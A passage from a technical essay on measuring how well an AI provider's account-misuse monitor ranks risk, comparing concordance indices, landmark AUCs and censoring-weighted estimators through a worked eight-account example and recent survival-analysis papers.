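If a high score on day 8 had raised the alarm that led the reviewer to open the case on day 9, this rule would discard one of the monitor's successes by leaving A out on day 10. Landmark times must therefore be close enough together for one to fall between the alarm and the review. Daily landmark times may be enough where reviews take a day or more, but a provider that reviews alarms within minutes would need to use the score that triggered the review.

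## Summarising the whole follow-up with a concordance index

A landmark analysis gives a separate AUC for every landmark time and window. A provider comparing a new monitor with its old one may prefer a single figure, and the usual choice is a concordance index.

### Comparable pairs and Harrell's index

A concordance index compares accounts in pairs, using only pairs in which it is clear whose misuse came first. One account must have an observed misuse event, and the other must still be open and free of misuse at that time. A and H are comparable because H was still open on day 15, when A's misuse event occurred. A and E are not comparable because E's user closed it on day 12, and nobody knows whether E would have had a misuse event before day 15. D and F aren't comparable either, since neither had an event.

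Harrell's index, which dates from 1982, is the share of comparable pairs in which the account with the earlier event had the higher score. Let *X* be the time at which observation of an account ended, and let δ be 1 if it ended with misuse and 0 if not. Then

*Ĉ* = Σ δ*ᵢ* 1(*Xᵢ* < *Xⱼ*) 1(*Mᵢ* > *Mⱼ*) / Σ δ*ᵢ* 1(*Xᵢ* < *Xⱼ*),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and both sums cover every ordered pair of accounts. For the eight accounts, it is easiest to take the misuse events one at a time and count how many of the remaining accounts each misuser outscored.

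| Event | Accounts compared | Correct, day 0 scores | Correct, latest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, day 6 | A, C, D, E, F, G, H | 7/7 | 7/7 |
| A, day 15 | C, D, F, G, H | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| C, day 25 | D, F, G | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All events | | 11/15 = 0.73 | 14/15 = 0.93 |

Harrell's index for the day 0 scores is therefore 0.73, while the hasty evaluator's AUC for the same scores was 0.53. Both are based on 15 pairs, but three of the pairs differ. Harrell's index leaves out three pairs whose order is unknown (A with E, C with E, and C with H), all of which the hasty evaluator had counted as errors. It adds the three pairs of misusers, all of which the day 0 scores rank correctly.

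### The first score or the latest one

The last column of the table uses the score each account had when the misuse happened. On day 15, for example, it compares A's 70 with the other accounts' day 10 scores. The resulting 0.93 is much higher than 0.73, but the two figures measure different things.

The 0.73 measures how well the provider could have predicted on day 0 the order in which accounts would misuse the model. That is relevant to decisions the provider makes once, such as how closely to vet a new customer. The 0.93 measures how often an account that was about to misuse the model had a higher score than the other accounts open at the time. This is more relevant to a review team that looks at current scores every day.

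The latest-score version does not account for how late the warning came. A monitor that updates every minute could score close to 1 by detecting misuse a minute before it happens. One remedy is to use only scores from some minimum time before each event. If we require at least six days' warning, the score used for A on day 15 is the 30 from day 0, and the score used for C on day 25 is the 35 from day 10. The index then falls to 12/15, or 0.80.

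### Concordance as an average of AUCs

Each row of the table is an incident/dynamic comparison, with one case and all the accounts still at risk. Heagerty and Zheng showed that this holds in general: the concordance index up to a time limit τ is a weighted average of incident/dynamic AUCs,

*C*(τ) = ∫ AUC(*t*) *w*(*t*) d*t* from 0 to τ, with *w*(*t*) = 2*f*(*t*)*S*(*t*) / (1 − *S*(τ)²).

Here *f*(*t*) is the density of misuse times, meaning the share of all accounts that misuse the model per day at time *t*.

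The weights come from comparing two accounts picked at random. The chance that the first has its event in a short interval d*t* around *t*, and that the second is still event-free then, is *f*(*t*)*S*(*t*)d*t*. Either account could be the one with the event, so we double this. When this happens, one account is an incident case and the other a dynamic control, and AUC(*t*) is the chance that the case has the higher score. The denominator is the chance that at least one of the two accounts has an event by τ, which makes the weights add up to 1.

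If only 1% of AI account holders misuse the model during the study, *S*(*t*) never falls below 0.99, so the weights are almost proportional to *f*(*t*) and every misuse event counts about equally. The concordance index is then roughly the share of open accounts that scored lower than the misuser's, averaged over misuse events.

This argument also applies to a score that changes over time. *ROC-Guided Survival Trees and Ensembles* (2018) states the incident/dynamic definition for a score that depends on changing inputs, and argues that the best possible score at each time is the hazard itself. The latest-score index is therefore higher for a monitor that tracks each account's current risk well, which seems right for a monitor that people consult every day.

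Another average is the integrated AUC, which Kim, Lai and Zhang (2026) report alongside the concordance index in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis*. It weights each cumulative/dynamic AUC by the share of events in the interval before it, and comes to 0.80 for the eight accounts' day 0 scores. The two measures can rank models differently. Over 54 datasets in which the inputs never changed, a Cox model had a higher average concordance index than one of the paper's new methods (0.695 against 0.675) but a lower integrated AUC (0.740 against 0.746). Neither gap is large compared with its uncertainty.

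### How departures change Harrell's index

Harrell's index depends on when accounts leave as well as on the scores. If E and H had stayed open to day 30 without misuse, there would have been three more comparable pairs, and the day 0 scores rank all three in the wrong order. The index would have been 11/18, or 0.61, instead of 0.73.

As the number of subjects grows, Harrell's index converges to the chance of a correct ranking among pairs where the first event comes before either subject would have been censored (Faruk, Palczewski and Aivaliotis, 2025, *A new discrimination measure for assessing predictive performance of non-linear survival models*). Two providers with equally good monitors could therefore get different values just because one provider's customers leave sooner, and a larger dataset would not remove that difference.

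Uno's index corrects for this by giving more weight to pairs in which the first event comes later. The next section explains how to calculate these weights. Up to day 30, Uno's index is 0.65 for the day 0 scores, compared with Harrell's 0.73. For the latest scores it is 0.89, compared with 0.93.

We can check the 0.65 with the formula for *C*(τ) by taking *f* and *S* from the Kaplan–Meier curve. The table shows the weight of each event.

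| Event | Share of accounts outscored, day 0 scores | Weight in Harrell's index | Weight from 2*f*(*t*)*S*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, day 6 | 1.00 | 47% | 35% |
| A, day 15 | 0.60 | 33% | 34% |
| C, day 25 | 0.33 | 20% | 32% |

The weighted average in the last column is 0.65, the same as Uno's index. Harrell's index is higher because it gives nearly half the weight to B, the misuser that the day 0 scores ranked best. If the monitor had done best on late events, Harrell's index would have been too low.

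Only departures before the time limit cause this problem. A provider might observe 100,000 accounts for 30 days and see misuse in 100 of them, so 99.9% of its records would be censored. If nearly all the censored accounts stayed open to day 30, Harrell's index up to day 30 would still be almost unbiased.

Faruk and colleagues point out a gap in the original proof for Uno's index. The proof needs the probability of remaining under observation to stay above some fixed positive number until the time limit. A monitor that removes every account above a certain score could easily break a condition like this for the accounts it rates most dangerous.

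### Indices for predicted survival curves and landmark times

Some models predict a survival curve for each subject instead of a single score, and two curves can cross. Suppose on day 0 a model gives A a 90% chance of getting past day 6 without misuse and a 50% chance of getting past day 15, and gives D chances of 80% and 70%. D looks riskier up to day 6 but A looks riskier up to day 15, so no single ranking of them is correct.

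Antolini's index handles this by comparing the two curves on the day of the earlier event:

*C* = P(*Sᵢ*(*Tᵢ*) < *Sⱼ*(*Tᵢ*) | *Tᵢ* < *Tⱼ*).

A misused the model on day 15, when its 50% was lower than D's 70%, so the pair counts as correct. If A had misused it on day 6, the same predictions would have counted as an error.

People often call Antolini's index "time-dependent", which is easy to misunderstand. The day of the comparison changes from pair to pair, but the survival curves may all come from day 0. The index can use updated information if the model recalculates its curves, but it then compares risk accumulated since the start. Suppose one account had a hazard of 0.1 a day for its first five days and none since, while another had no hazard until yesterday, when it jumped to 0.2. Their survival probabilities are exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(−0.2) = 0.82, so Antolini's index ranks the first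 account as riskier, even though a reviewer should look at the second.

The landmark version suits updated scores better. Nguyen and Guilloux (2026) use it in *DynSurvX* to test models that update their predictions for patients with liver disease and breast cancer. They rank patients at landmark time *s* by their predicted chance of surviving to *s* + *w*. The index *C*(*s*, *w*) is the share of pairs ranked correctly, counting only pairs in which one patient has the event inside the window while the other is still under observation. Kim and colleagues also use updated versions of the concordance index on six datasets with repeated measurements.

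With the day 10 scores and a window to day 25, A outscores all five accounts still open on day 15, and C outscores two of the three still open on day 25. The landmark index is therefore 7/8, or 0.88, and with the day 0 scores it would be 4/8. The landmark AUC for the same window was 0.83. The landmark index can use H, which was open when A misused the model, but it also counts the order of A's and C's events. A provider that only wants to know which accounts will misuse the model in the next 15 days may not care about that order. Nguyen and Guilloux's formula has no censoring weights, so, like Harrell's index, it depends on which accounts leave.

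| Index | What it compares in each pair | Does it accept updated scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Harrell's, Uno's | One score per account | Only if the evaluator looks up the latest score at each event |
| Heagerty and Zheng's | Scores at the time of the earlier event | Yes |
| Antolini's | Predicted survival to the time of the earlier event | Partly, because it ranks by accumulated risk |
| Landmark | Scores at the landmark time | Yes, up to the landmark time |

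For a misuse monitor, the best single figure is probably the latest-score index with Uno's weights and a minimum warning period. The landmark AUCs should still appear next to it, since an average can hide the fact that a monitor works well on new accounts but badly on old ones.

### Software can change the answer

Two evaluators who both report "the C-index" may have calculated different things. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *The C-index Multiverse*, compared the available R and Python packages on data from 1,937 breast cancer patients, using five survival models. These are the results for two of the packages:

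| Model | Weighted index up to 10 years | Antolini's index |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.635 | 0.632 |
| Random survival forest | 0.640 | 0.659 |
| Cox-Time (neural network) | 0.641 | 0.649 |
| DeepSurv (neural network) | 0.640 | 0.634 |
| DeepHit (neural network) | 0.591 | 0.660 |

DeepHit ranks worst in one column and best in the other. Sierra and colleagues attribute this mainly to its training, which rewards the same kind of ranking that Antolini's index measures. They warn of "C-hacking", where researchers choose the version of the concordance index that favours their own model.

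Much of the variation came from the step that turns a survival curve into one number, which a monitor that already produces a single score doesn't need. Other differences between packages would still affect a provider. The Python package pysurvival reports the larger of *C* and 1 − *C*, so a monitor that ranked 70% of pairs backwards would appear to have an index of 0.70. It also applies censoring weights but offers no time limit, so a few late events can dominate the result. Two other packages offer a time limit but don't apply it by default.

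Tied scores made almost no difference in the breast cancer data because there were few of them, but they could matter a lot for a monitor that sorts accounts into a few risk tiers. Suppose the monitor put B, D and E in a high tier on day 0 and the rest in a low one. Of the 15 comparable pairs, 5 would be correct, 2 wrong and 8 tied. The index would be 0.60 if ties count as half, 0.33 if they count as errors and 0.71 if the evaluator drops them. Counting ties as half is the sensible choice, because a monitor that put every account in one tier would then get 0.50.

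In simulations based on the same patients, the unweighted indices became more biased as censoring increased. The weighted index was closer to the true value on average but varied more from sample to sample. An evaluator should therefore report the formula, the software, the time limit and the treatment of ties and censoring, and use the same settings for every monitor in a comparison.

### The case against the concordance index

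*Position: Stop Chasing the C-index when Evaluating Survival Analysis Models* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers use the concordance index for purposes it doesn't suit. The index depends only on the order of the predictions. If a model predicted that every event would take twice as long as it did, its concordance index would still be perfect. For the same reason, the index doesn't measure calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match how often events happen.

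Their evidence is a survey of 92 papers from 2023 to 2025. They judged that about 72% used measures that didn't fully fit the paper's stated aim or its censoring. One example is a model designed to predict when leukaemia patients would have an event, which its developers tested only with Harrell's index. A paper could fall short by using the wrong measure or by failing to justify its assumptions about censoring, so the 72% doesn't mean that the concordance index was the wrong choice in all of those papers.

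Lillelund and colleagues also fitted the same type of model to simulated data, varying only the censoring. The model's true concordance was 0.634 when censoring was unrelated to the event time. It fell to 0.609 as they made the two more strongly related, because the model was learning from distorted data. The indices that can be calculated from the censored records became increasingly inaccurate, and could even make the model appear to improve. This result is more worrying for AI providers than the survey, since a provider that removes accounts because they look dangerous creates this kind of relationship.

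A review queue needs a ranking. A team that can read 50 accounts a day has to know which 50 to read, and whether the top account's risk is 2% or 20% makes no difference to that choice. Lillelund and colleagues accept this. Their first recommendation is to choose the measure that fits the goal, and they say that ranking goals, such as deciding which patients get a scarce medical resource first, call for a concordance index or an AUC.

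I think this reply only partly answers the first criticism, because a review queue uses only the top of the ranking. The index rises by the same amount whether a misuser moves up from 50,000th to 40,000th or from 10,001st to 1st, but only the second move would get the account reviewed. A provider that wants to use the score to ban accounts automatically, or to estimate how much misuse to expect, needs more than a ranking.

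Lillelund and colleagues argue that censoring needn't bias the concordance index equally for every model, so comparisons between models can be unfair even when they are tested on the same data. For example, if an old misuse monitor decided which accounts were removed, the accounts it rated highest have the shortest records, and a new monitor that rates different accounts highest will lose different pairs.

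### What the newer alternatives change

Faruk and colleagues' new measure adds Uno's weights to Antolini's index. They found that without the weights, the index can be too high or too low, depending on whether the model predicts better at the times when most subjects are still under observation. The weights correct this if censoring is unrelated to both the event time and the subject's characteristics. Removing accounts based on their scores would violate this condition, just as it violates the assumption behind the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

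Sierra and colleagues note that a model with incorrect survival curves can have a higher expected Antolini index than a model with the true ones. As a second alternative, they point to a 2025 measure by Gandy and Matcham that compares hazards instead and doesn't have this flaw under stated conditions. This fits with the earlier result that the hazard is the best possible score at each moment.

Hartman and Richards (2026), in *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models*, take into account how far apart two scores are. A concordance index gives the same credit whether the misuser scored 51 against 50 or 90 against 10. Their method models the chance that subject *i* has the event before subject *j* as a smooth function of the difference in their scores *R*:

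P(*Tᵢ* < *Tⱼ*) = exp(ν(*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*)) / (1 + exp(ν(*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*))).

The larger ν is, the more confident a given gap in scores makes us about who will have the event first. A useless score has ν = 0, so the odds ratio exp(ν) equals 1.

Adding two strong predictors, hormone receptor levels and the number of affected lymph nodes, to a weak model of breast cancer recurrence raised the concordance index from 0.53 to 0.64, which many researchers would still consider poor. The odds ratio for a difference of one standard deviation rose from 1.11 to 1.88. The index stayed low because most patients had similar values of both predictors, which made most pairs nearly impossible to rank. When two patients' scores were two or three standard deviations apart, the expanded model ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly.

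The plot of this function is more useful than the claim that the new measure is more sensitive. In one of Hartman and Richards' simulations, adding a strong predictor raised the concordance index from 0.55 to 0.61, an increase of 11%, and the odds ratio from 1.31 to 1.94, an increase of 48%. These percentages can't be used to judge which measure is more sensitive, because the two scales are so different. A useless score has an index of 0.5, so the index's margin over chance more than doubled, from 0.05 to 0.11.

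The problem they describe is also likely to be smaller for misuse monitors. Most of their simulated subjects had the event, so many pairs consisted of two ordinary subjects with similar scores. When misuse is rare, nearly every comparable pair consists of a misuser and an account with no known misuse. Most of these pairs would have similar scores only if most misusers scored about the same as other accounts, in which case a low index would be fair. The method could still help a provider decide how far apart two scores should be before a reviewer chooses one account over the other.

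### A test case from chatbot conversations

*Time-To-Inconsistency* shows how hard it can be to interpret a high concordance index. It uses conversations with nine language models. Each conversation starts with a correct answer and continues for up to eight rounds, and the event is the first answer inconsistent with the correct one. Conversations with no such answer are censored after round eight. Since every conversation has the same time limit, the censoring problem with Harrell's index doesn't arise.

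On held-out conversations, Harrell's index was 0.845 for a random survival forest, 0.861 and 0.868 for two Cox models, and between 0.869 and 0.874 for six accelerated failure time models, which estimate how each input stretches or shortens the time to the event. These values are high, but the inputs include which language model was answering, along with the subject and difficulty of the question. Some of the 0.874 must come from the fact that some language models give in sooner than others. Comparing only conversations with the same language model would show how much the conversation itself adds. A misuse monitor's index could be raised in a similar way if its inputs included whether an account is free or paid.

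The more serious doubt is about timing. The main inputs measure "drift", or how much the meaning of the user's messages changes from one round to the next. The accelerated failure time models use a summary of each conversation's drift, but the paper doesn't state at which round the summary stops. If it stops when the conversation fails, the total depends on how long the conversation lasted, which is what the models are meant to predict. A conversation that fails in round three has two changes to add up, while one that lasts eight rounds has seven. If the summary covers all eight rounds, it includes messages sent after the failure. In both cases the model would use information that a live monitor wouldn't have.

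Such a leak would produce one of the paper's surprising findings, that more cumulative drift went with longer survival. In the accelerated failure time models, cumulative drift lengthened the time to failure by an estimated factor of 1.4 to 2.6. But cumulative drift was also protective in the Cox models, which compare conversations at the same round, so the leak can't be the whole explanation.

The risk groups have the same problem. The text defines high-risk conversations as the quarter with the most cumulative drift, and reports that they lasted a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones. Survival times count from round one, when cumulative drift is zero for every conversation, so nobody could have formed these groups at the start. The definition also conflicts with the finding that cumulative drift is protective. The results table gives a slightly different median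 for each statistical model, which suggests that the groups came from each model's predicted risk instead. Those predictions would still depend on when the drift summaries stop.

The paper also uses one of its models as a monitor that raises an alert when the predicted chance of failure in the next two rounds is high enough. It alerted on 76% of 88 failing conversations before they failed and on 19% of 52 that never did. A simple threshold on drift alerted on 62% and 32%. These alert rates are closer to what a provider needs than a concordance index, but they depend on the same summaries. The sample of 140 conversations is also oddly small. The full dataset has 36,951 turns, so a fifth of its conversations should number at least 800.

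A landmark analysis at round three, counting failures in rounds four to eight, would settle the question of timing.

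## Accounts that leave for reasons unrelated to misuse

Most calculations so far either left out accounts E and H or tried every possible outcome for them. A real provider loses far too many accounts to try every outcome. The usual solution is inverse probability of censoring weighting, which gives each observed account more weight the less likely it was to remain observed. Simple weights are enough if departures are unrelated to the scores, but users with high scores may well leave sooner or later than others. The next section covers removal by the provider, which is a harder case.

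### What ends observation

The simplest reason an evaluator loses sight of an account is that the data end. If the evaluator measures time by calendar date and chooses windows that close before the data end, this cuts off no account within a window. If the evaluator measures time by account age, the newest accounts have the shortest records. This causes no problem as long as new accounts are no riskier than older ones were at the same age.

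When a subscription lapses, observation continues if the user moves to a free plan and the monitor keeps working. If access ends, the lapse is like an account closure, and it probably depends on activity, since people tend to cancel services they have stopped using.

Deleting an account's logs ends observation even when the account stays open, because reviewers can no longer confirm misuse. Deleting everyone's logs after the same number of days is unrelated to the scores. But if the provider keeps flagged conversations for longer, accounts with low scores disappear from the data first.

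Li, Acharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative/Dynamic Time-Dependent ROC Analysis for Left-Truncated and Right-Censored Data*, distinguish two kinds of censoring. The first is unrelated to both the score and the event time, and the second is related to the event time only through recorded characteristics. Weights can correct for both, but the second kind needs weights that use those characteristics, which for an AI account might include the score, the number of messages and the type of plan.

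Neither kind of weight can correct for dependent censoring, which is still related to the misuse time after adjusting for everything measured. For example, a user might close an account after deciding to carry out an attack with another company's model. If the logs contain no sign of this decision, the account looks the same as one closed because its user finished a project.

### Why leaving these accounts out biases the AUC

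Excluding accounts that left biases the AUC even if they left completely at random. Suppose 200 accounts would misuse the model within 30 days, 100 of them on day 5 and 100 on day 25. The early misusers outscore 90% of harmless accounts on average and the late ones outscore 60%, so the true AUC is 0.75. On day 15, a random half of all open accounts leave. The evaluator then counts all 100 early misusers but only 50 late ones, and gets an AUC of 0.80.

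The bias comes from the cases, because late misusers have had more time to leave before their misuse. The remaining harmless accounts are a random half of the original ones, so their scores are still representative. Kamarudin and colleagues note that random censoring leaves the specificity unbiased but can bias the sensitivity and the AUC. Counting each late misuser twice brings the AUC back to 0.75.

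If only 5% of accounts had left on day 15, the AUC would have been 0.754. Random departures therefore matter little when the window is short and few users leave.

### Building the weights

Computing the weights requires an estimate of *K*(*t*), the probability that an account is still under observation at time *t*. The evaluator can get one from the Kaplan–Meier estimator by treating leaving as the event and misuse as censoring.

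| Departure | Accounts observed just before | Chance of staying | *K*(*t*) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, day 12 | 7 | 6/7 | 6/7 = 0.857 |
| H, day 18 | 5 | 4/5 | 24/35 = 0.686 |

Each case gets a weight of 1/*K* at the time of its misuse. B misused the model before anyone left, so its weight is 1. A's weight is 7/6 and C's is 35/24. Each control gets a weight of 1/*K*(*t*), where *t* is the time of the evaluation. An account that left before *t* without misuse gets a weight of zero.

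When an account leaves, its weight is divided equally among the accounts still open. When E leaves, the other six open accounts each receive a sixth of its weight. This raises H's weight to 7/6, which is split equally among C, D, F and G when H leaves. At day 20, the weights of the two cases and four controls add up to 8, the original number of accounts. The cases have 27% of the total weight, which matches the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability of misuse by day 20.

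The weighted AUC counts each pair in proportion to the product of its two weights:

AUC(*t*) = Σ *WᵢWⱼ* 1(*Mᵢ* > *Mⱼ*) / Σ *WᵢWⱼ*,

where both sums cover every pair of a case *i*, with observed misuse by *t*, and a control *j*, still observed and free of misuse after *t*. The controls all have the same weight, so it cancels out, as Blanche and colleagues point out. The AUC is then a weighted average of the share of controls that each case outscores. On the day 0 scores, B outscores all four controls at day 20 and A outscores three, so

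AUC = (1 × 4/4 + 7/6 × 3/4) / (1 + 7/6) = 0.865.

The landmark AUC from day 10 to day 25 works the same way. A has a weight of 7/6, and C, which the monitor ranked less well, has a weight of 35/24.

| Measure | E and H left out | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative/dynamic AUC at day 20, day 0 scores | 0.875 | 0.865 |
| Landmark AUC, days 10 to 25, day 10 scores | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| Landmark AUC, days 10 to 25, day 0 scores | 0.50 | 0.48 |

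The gain from updating the scores is still 0.33, because the day 10 scores improve A's share and C's share by the same amount.

### Restarting the weights at each landmark time

A landmark analysis describes only the accounts at risk at the landmark time *s*, so it doesn't need to correct for accounts that left earlier. Hashemi and colleagues therefore use *K*(*u*)/*K*(*s*), the probability that an account observed at *s* is still observed at time *u*.

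No account had left by day 10, so restarting the weights then changes nothing. At a landmark time just after A's misuse on day 15, E has already left and only H leaves later, so C's weight is 5/4 instead of 35/24. From day 20 onwards, no account leaves and every weight is 1.

Restarting Kaplan–Meier weights at *s* doesn't affect the AUC, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. Restarting does matter if the chance of staying depends on the score, because the multiplier then differs between accounts. Without the restart, the weights would make the remaining accounts represent others that were no longer at risk at *s*.

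### When departures follow the score

The weighted AUC of 0.865 at day 20 is still higher than any value possible had E and H stayed (0.73 to 0.81). The Kaplan–Meier weights depend on when E and H left, not on their scores. They divide E's share equally among the remaining accounts, including F, although E scored 40 on day 0 and F scored 10. The resulting error would average out over many accounts if departures were random, but here both departing accounts had scores of 35 or more.

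The remedy is to estimate each account's chance of staying from accounts with similar scores. With only eight accounts, the best we can do is two groups, those that scored at least 30 on day 0 (A, B, D, E and H) and those that scored less (C, F and G). No account in the lower group left, so its weights are all 1. In the upper group, one of four open accounts left on day 12 and one of two on day 18. A's weight is therefore 4/3 and D's is 8/3, because D represents much of E and H as well as itself. The weighted AUC is 0.73. This is more plausible than 0.865, but it depends heavily on D, the only control left in the upper group.

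Departures that depend on the score can bias the AUC in either direction. Suppose a monitor gives only two scores, high and low. Of the accounts that will misuse the model, 60% score high, compared with 20% of the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.70. On day 10, half of the high-scoring accounts leave and all the low-scoring ones stay.

| When misuse happens | Misusers observed with a high score | Controls with a high score | AUC without correction |
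|---|---|---|---|
| All before day 10 | 60% | 11% | 0.74 |
| All after day 10 | 43% | 11% | 0.66 |

Kaplan–Meier weights would not change either figure, because they give every case within a row the same weight. Counting each high scorer twice if it was observed after day 10 corrects both figures to 0.70.

The chance of leaving may also depend on an account's later scores and activity. In the landmark analysis from day 10, only A and E had current scores above 50. If we group the accounts by current score, A receives E's whole share and the AUC rises from 0.815 to 0.87. With more data, the evaluator could fit a Cox model for the chance of leaving each day, using the latest score, recent message counts and type of plan. The risk scores being tested must stay frozen at the landmark time, but the weights for each day can use anything recorded up to that day, because they are used to adjust for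 accounts leaving, not to predict misuse. *Assessing predictive discrimination performance of biomarkers* takes a related approach, using several repeatedly measured risk factors in a joint model to account for the link between censoring and the event.

Standard software doesn't model censoring with the score and other variables by default. The manual for the R package timeROC, *Time-Dependent ROC Curve and AUC for Censored Survival Data* (Blanche, 2019), lists Kaplan–Meier weights as the default. The package can do so, but it calculates confidence intervals only for the Kaplan–Meier weights. To get intervals with the other weights, the evaluator has to resample accounts, as in a landmark analysis, and estimate the weights again each time.

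### Comparing the estimators

*Time-Dependent ROC Curves for Censored Survival Data and a Diagnostic Marker* (Heagerty, Lumley and Pepe, 2000) proposed two estimators that use survival curves to deal with departures, as an alternative to weighting. The simple estimator calculates a Kaplan–Meier curve for the accounts above each threshold. This can give impossible results. At day 20 in our example, the estimated sensitivity is 108% at a threshold of 30 and falls to 104% when the threshold drops to 25. The simple estimator also assumes that departures are unrelated to the score.

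The nearest-neighbour estimator calculates a survival curve for each account from the accounts with similar scores. It always gives valid probabilities, and it allows departures to depend on the score. The evaluator has to choose the span, the share of accounts that counts as similar. A wide span makes accounts with quite different scores look equally risky, which pulls the AUC towards 0.5.

Li, Hu and Greene (2015), in *A Simple Method to Estimate the Time-dependent ROC Curve Under Right Censoring*, instead keep every known outcome and split each account with an unknown outcome into a fraction of a case and a fraction of a control. The case fraction is the probability that the account would have had the event between leaving and time *t*, estimated from subjects with similar scores. We have too few accounts for this, so we use the overall Kaplan–Meier curve, which makes E one sixth of a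 case at day 20 and H entirely a control. The AUC is then 0.76, which is inside the possible range because this method uses the scores of the accounts that left.

| Method | Allows departures to depend on the score? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out accounts that left | No | Biased even if departures are random |
| Simple Kaplan–Meier | No | Can give impossible sensitivities |
| Kaplan–Meier weights | No | Ignore the scores of accounts that left |
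| Nearest neighbour | Yes | Sensitive to the span |
| Weights conditional on the score | Yes | A few accounts can get very large weights |
| Fractional cases | Yes, if the fractions depend on the score | Needs a good estimate of risk at each score |

Li, Hu and Greene tested their method in simulations where the true AUC was 0.780. In some of them, the score had a correlation of −0.4 or 0.4 with the logarithm of the censoring time. These are the average errors with 500 subjects, as a percentage of the true AUC:

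| Who leaves sooner | Share censored | Simple Kaplan–Meier | Fractional cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 66% | +7.4% | −0.6% |
| Low scorers | 63% | −8.5% | −0.3% |
| High scorers | 21% | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| Low scorers | 26% | −1.1% | +0.4% |

With heavy censoring, the simple estimator would give an AUC of about 0.84 or 0.71 for the same score, depending on who left sooner. The errors were nearly as large with 200 subjects, so they come from the method, and more data would not remove them. The errors almost disappeared when about a quarter of subjects were censored.

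The nearest-neighbour estimator did surprisingly badly when departures were random. With 64% of 500 subjects censored, its AUC was 2.4% too low with a span of 5% and 16% too low with a span of 40%. The fractional method's error grew only from 0.3% to 4% over the same spans. But Li, Hu and Greene's main comparison is a little unfair to the nearest-neighbour estimator, because they used a span of 10%, somewhat wider than the formula in the software's example would give.

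In *Review and comparison of ROC curve estimators for a time-dependent outcome*, Blanche, Dartigues and Jacqmin-Gadda (2013) found in simulations that censoring weights conditional on the score performed as well as the nearest-neighbour estimator, while methods that ignored score-dependent censoring could be badly biased. They also compared the methods on data from PAQUID, a French study of older people, using a score that combined age and a cognitive test to predict dementia. Censoring clearly depended on the score, and the methods gave appreciably different ROC curves.

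Some evidence also suggests that the choice of method matters less. Martínez-Camblor, Bayón and Pérez-Fernández (2015), in *Cumulative/dynamic ROC curve estimation*, compared five estimators, including one that left out subjects of unknown status, and concluded that a modest dependence between score and censoring made little difference. In data on Spanish patients with chronic lung disease, the five ROC curves at ten years were nearly the same, although only 1,410 of more than 3,300 patients had a known status by then.

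I think their conclusion is too reassuring. Adding the dependence barely changed the errors, but in the simulations with 50% censoring, 200 subjects and a strong score, leaving out subjects with unknown outcomes gave an average error 2.4 times that of the best method at the latest time. The five methods had similar errors at the earliest time. Their samples of 100 or 200 were also small enough for random error to hide some of the bias. An AI provider with a million accounts would have much less random error, so most of the remaining error would be bias.

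For misuse monitors, weights conditional on the score seem the best default. Li, Hu and Greene object that these weights require a model of censoring, which is usually of no scientific interest. But a provider sees thousands of ordinary departures and perhaps a few dozen misuse events, so it can estimate the chance of leaving at each score much more precisely than the chance of misuse. It makes sense to also report the AUC with Kaplan–Meier weights. A large gap between the two AUCs means that departures are related to the scores, and that the result depends on how well the evaluator has modelled those departures.

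Some estimators are unsuitable because they assume the event is common. Li, Acharjee and colleagues developed two sets of weights that correct for late entry and censoring together. One set uses only subjects whose event was eventually observed, even as controls. At day 20 this would leave C as the only control and give an AUC of 1.00. The other set uses everyone still at risk as a control and performed better in their simulations.

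They also warn that estimates become unstable when few subjects are at risk. With late entry, this can happen at the youngest ages, and the error then carries over to every later time. If only two accounts are under observation at age 1 day and one leaves, the estimated chance of staying halves and every later weight doubles. They therefore ignore times when fewer than *n*^0.25 of the *n* subjects are at risk, a threshold of 10 accounts in a dataset of 10,000.

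### Quiet accounts and old scores

The provider can't tell whether a silent user has left for good, but an open account should usually still be counted as at risk because the provider would see any misuse. The other cases also depend on whether the provider would still see misuse.

| Situation | Is the account still under observation? | Which score to use |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, but open and logged | Yes | The last one, however old |
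| Closed by the user | No, from the day of closure | None at later landmark times |
| Open, but its logs are gone | No, from the first day without logs | None at later landmark times |
| Active again after a silence | Yes, including the silent days | The last one until the monitor updates it |

Suppose D's user sends nothing after day 10 but leaves the account open. D is still a control in the landmark analysis from day 10 to day 25, and its score of 40 is still wrongly ranked above C's 35. If an evaluator ended D's observation at its last message, D would no longer count as a control, and the AUC would rise from 0.83 to 1.00 because C and D are the only wrongly ranked pair.

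Keeping silent accounts can inflate the AUC, because abandoned accounts are easy to distinguish from misusing ones. Suppose a monitor has an AUC of 0.70 against active accounts and 0.95 against abandoned ones, most of which have low scores. If half of the controls are abandoned, the overall AUC is 0.825, and if 90% are, it is 0.925. The evaluator should therefore also report an AUC for accounts that were active in, say, the 30 days before the landmark time. Restricting the analysis to accounts that are active after the landmark time would select them using future information, as the 12-observation filter in SAFE's test data does.

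A silent account's score also becomes stale, because it describes the account as it was some time ago. Statisticians call this problem "ageing covariates". Velasco-Pardo and colleagues note that analysts fitting a landmark model often end follow-up at the close of the prediction window, so that the model doesn't rely on an old measurement for too long. Short windows help in evaluating a monitor for the same reason.

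If the monitor scores every message, an old score is still up to date when the user has sent nothing since. But some monitors may check quiet accounts less often than busy ones, so a quiet account may have several messages that haven't been scored. The monitor could have used those messages, so any loss of discrimination from omitting them is a weakness of its scoring schedule. To measure that loss, the evaluator can rescore the accounts using all messages sent up to the landmark time, then compare the AUCs of the original and new scores on the same accounts.

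Old scores may also come from an old version of the monitor. If the provider retrains it on day 15 and the new version scores everyone 20 points higher, active accounts gain 20 points on silent ones, which keep their old scores, even if the active accounts have done nothing suspicious. Since an account must be active to misuse the model, this could raise the AUC even though the new version is no better at recognising misuse. The evaluator can check for this by running the new version on the old logs, so that every account's score comes from the same version.

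## What a removed account counts as

Users who close their accounts often do so for reasons unrelated to misuse, but when the provider removes an account, the score under evaluation is usually part of the reason.

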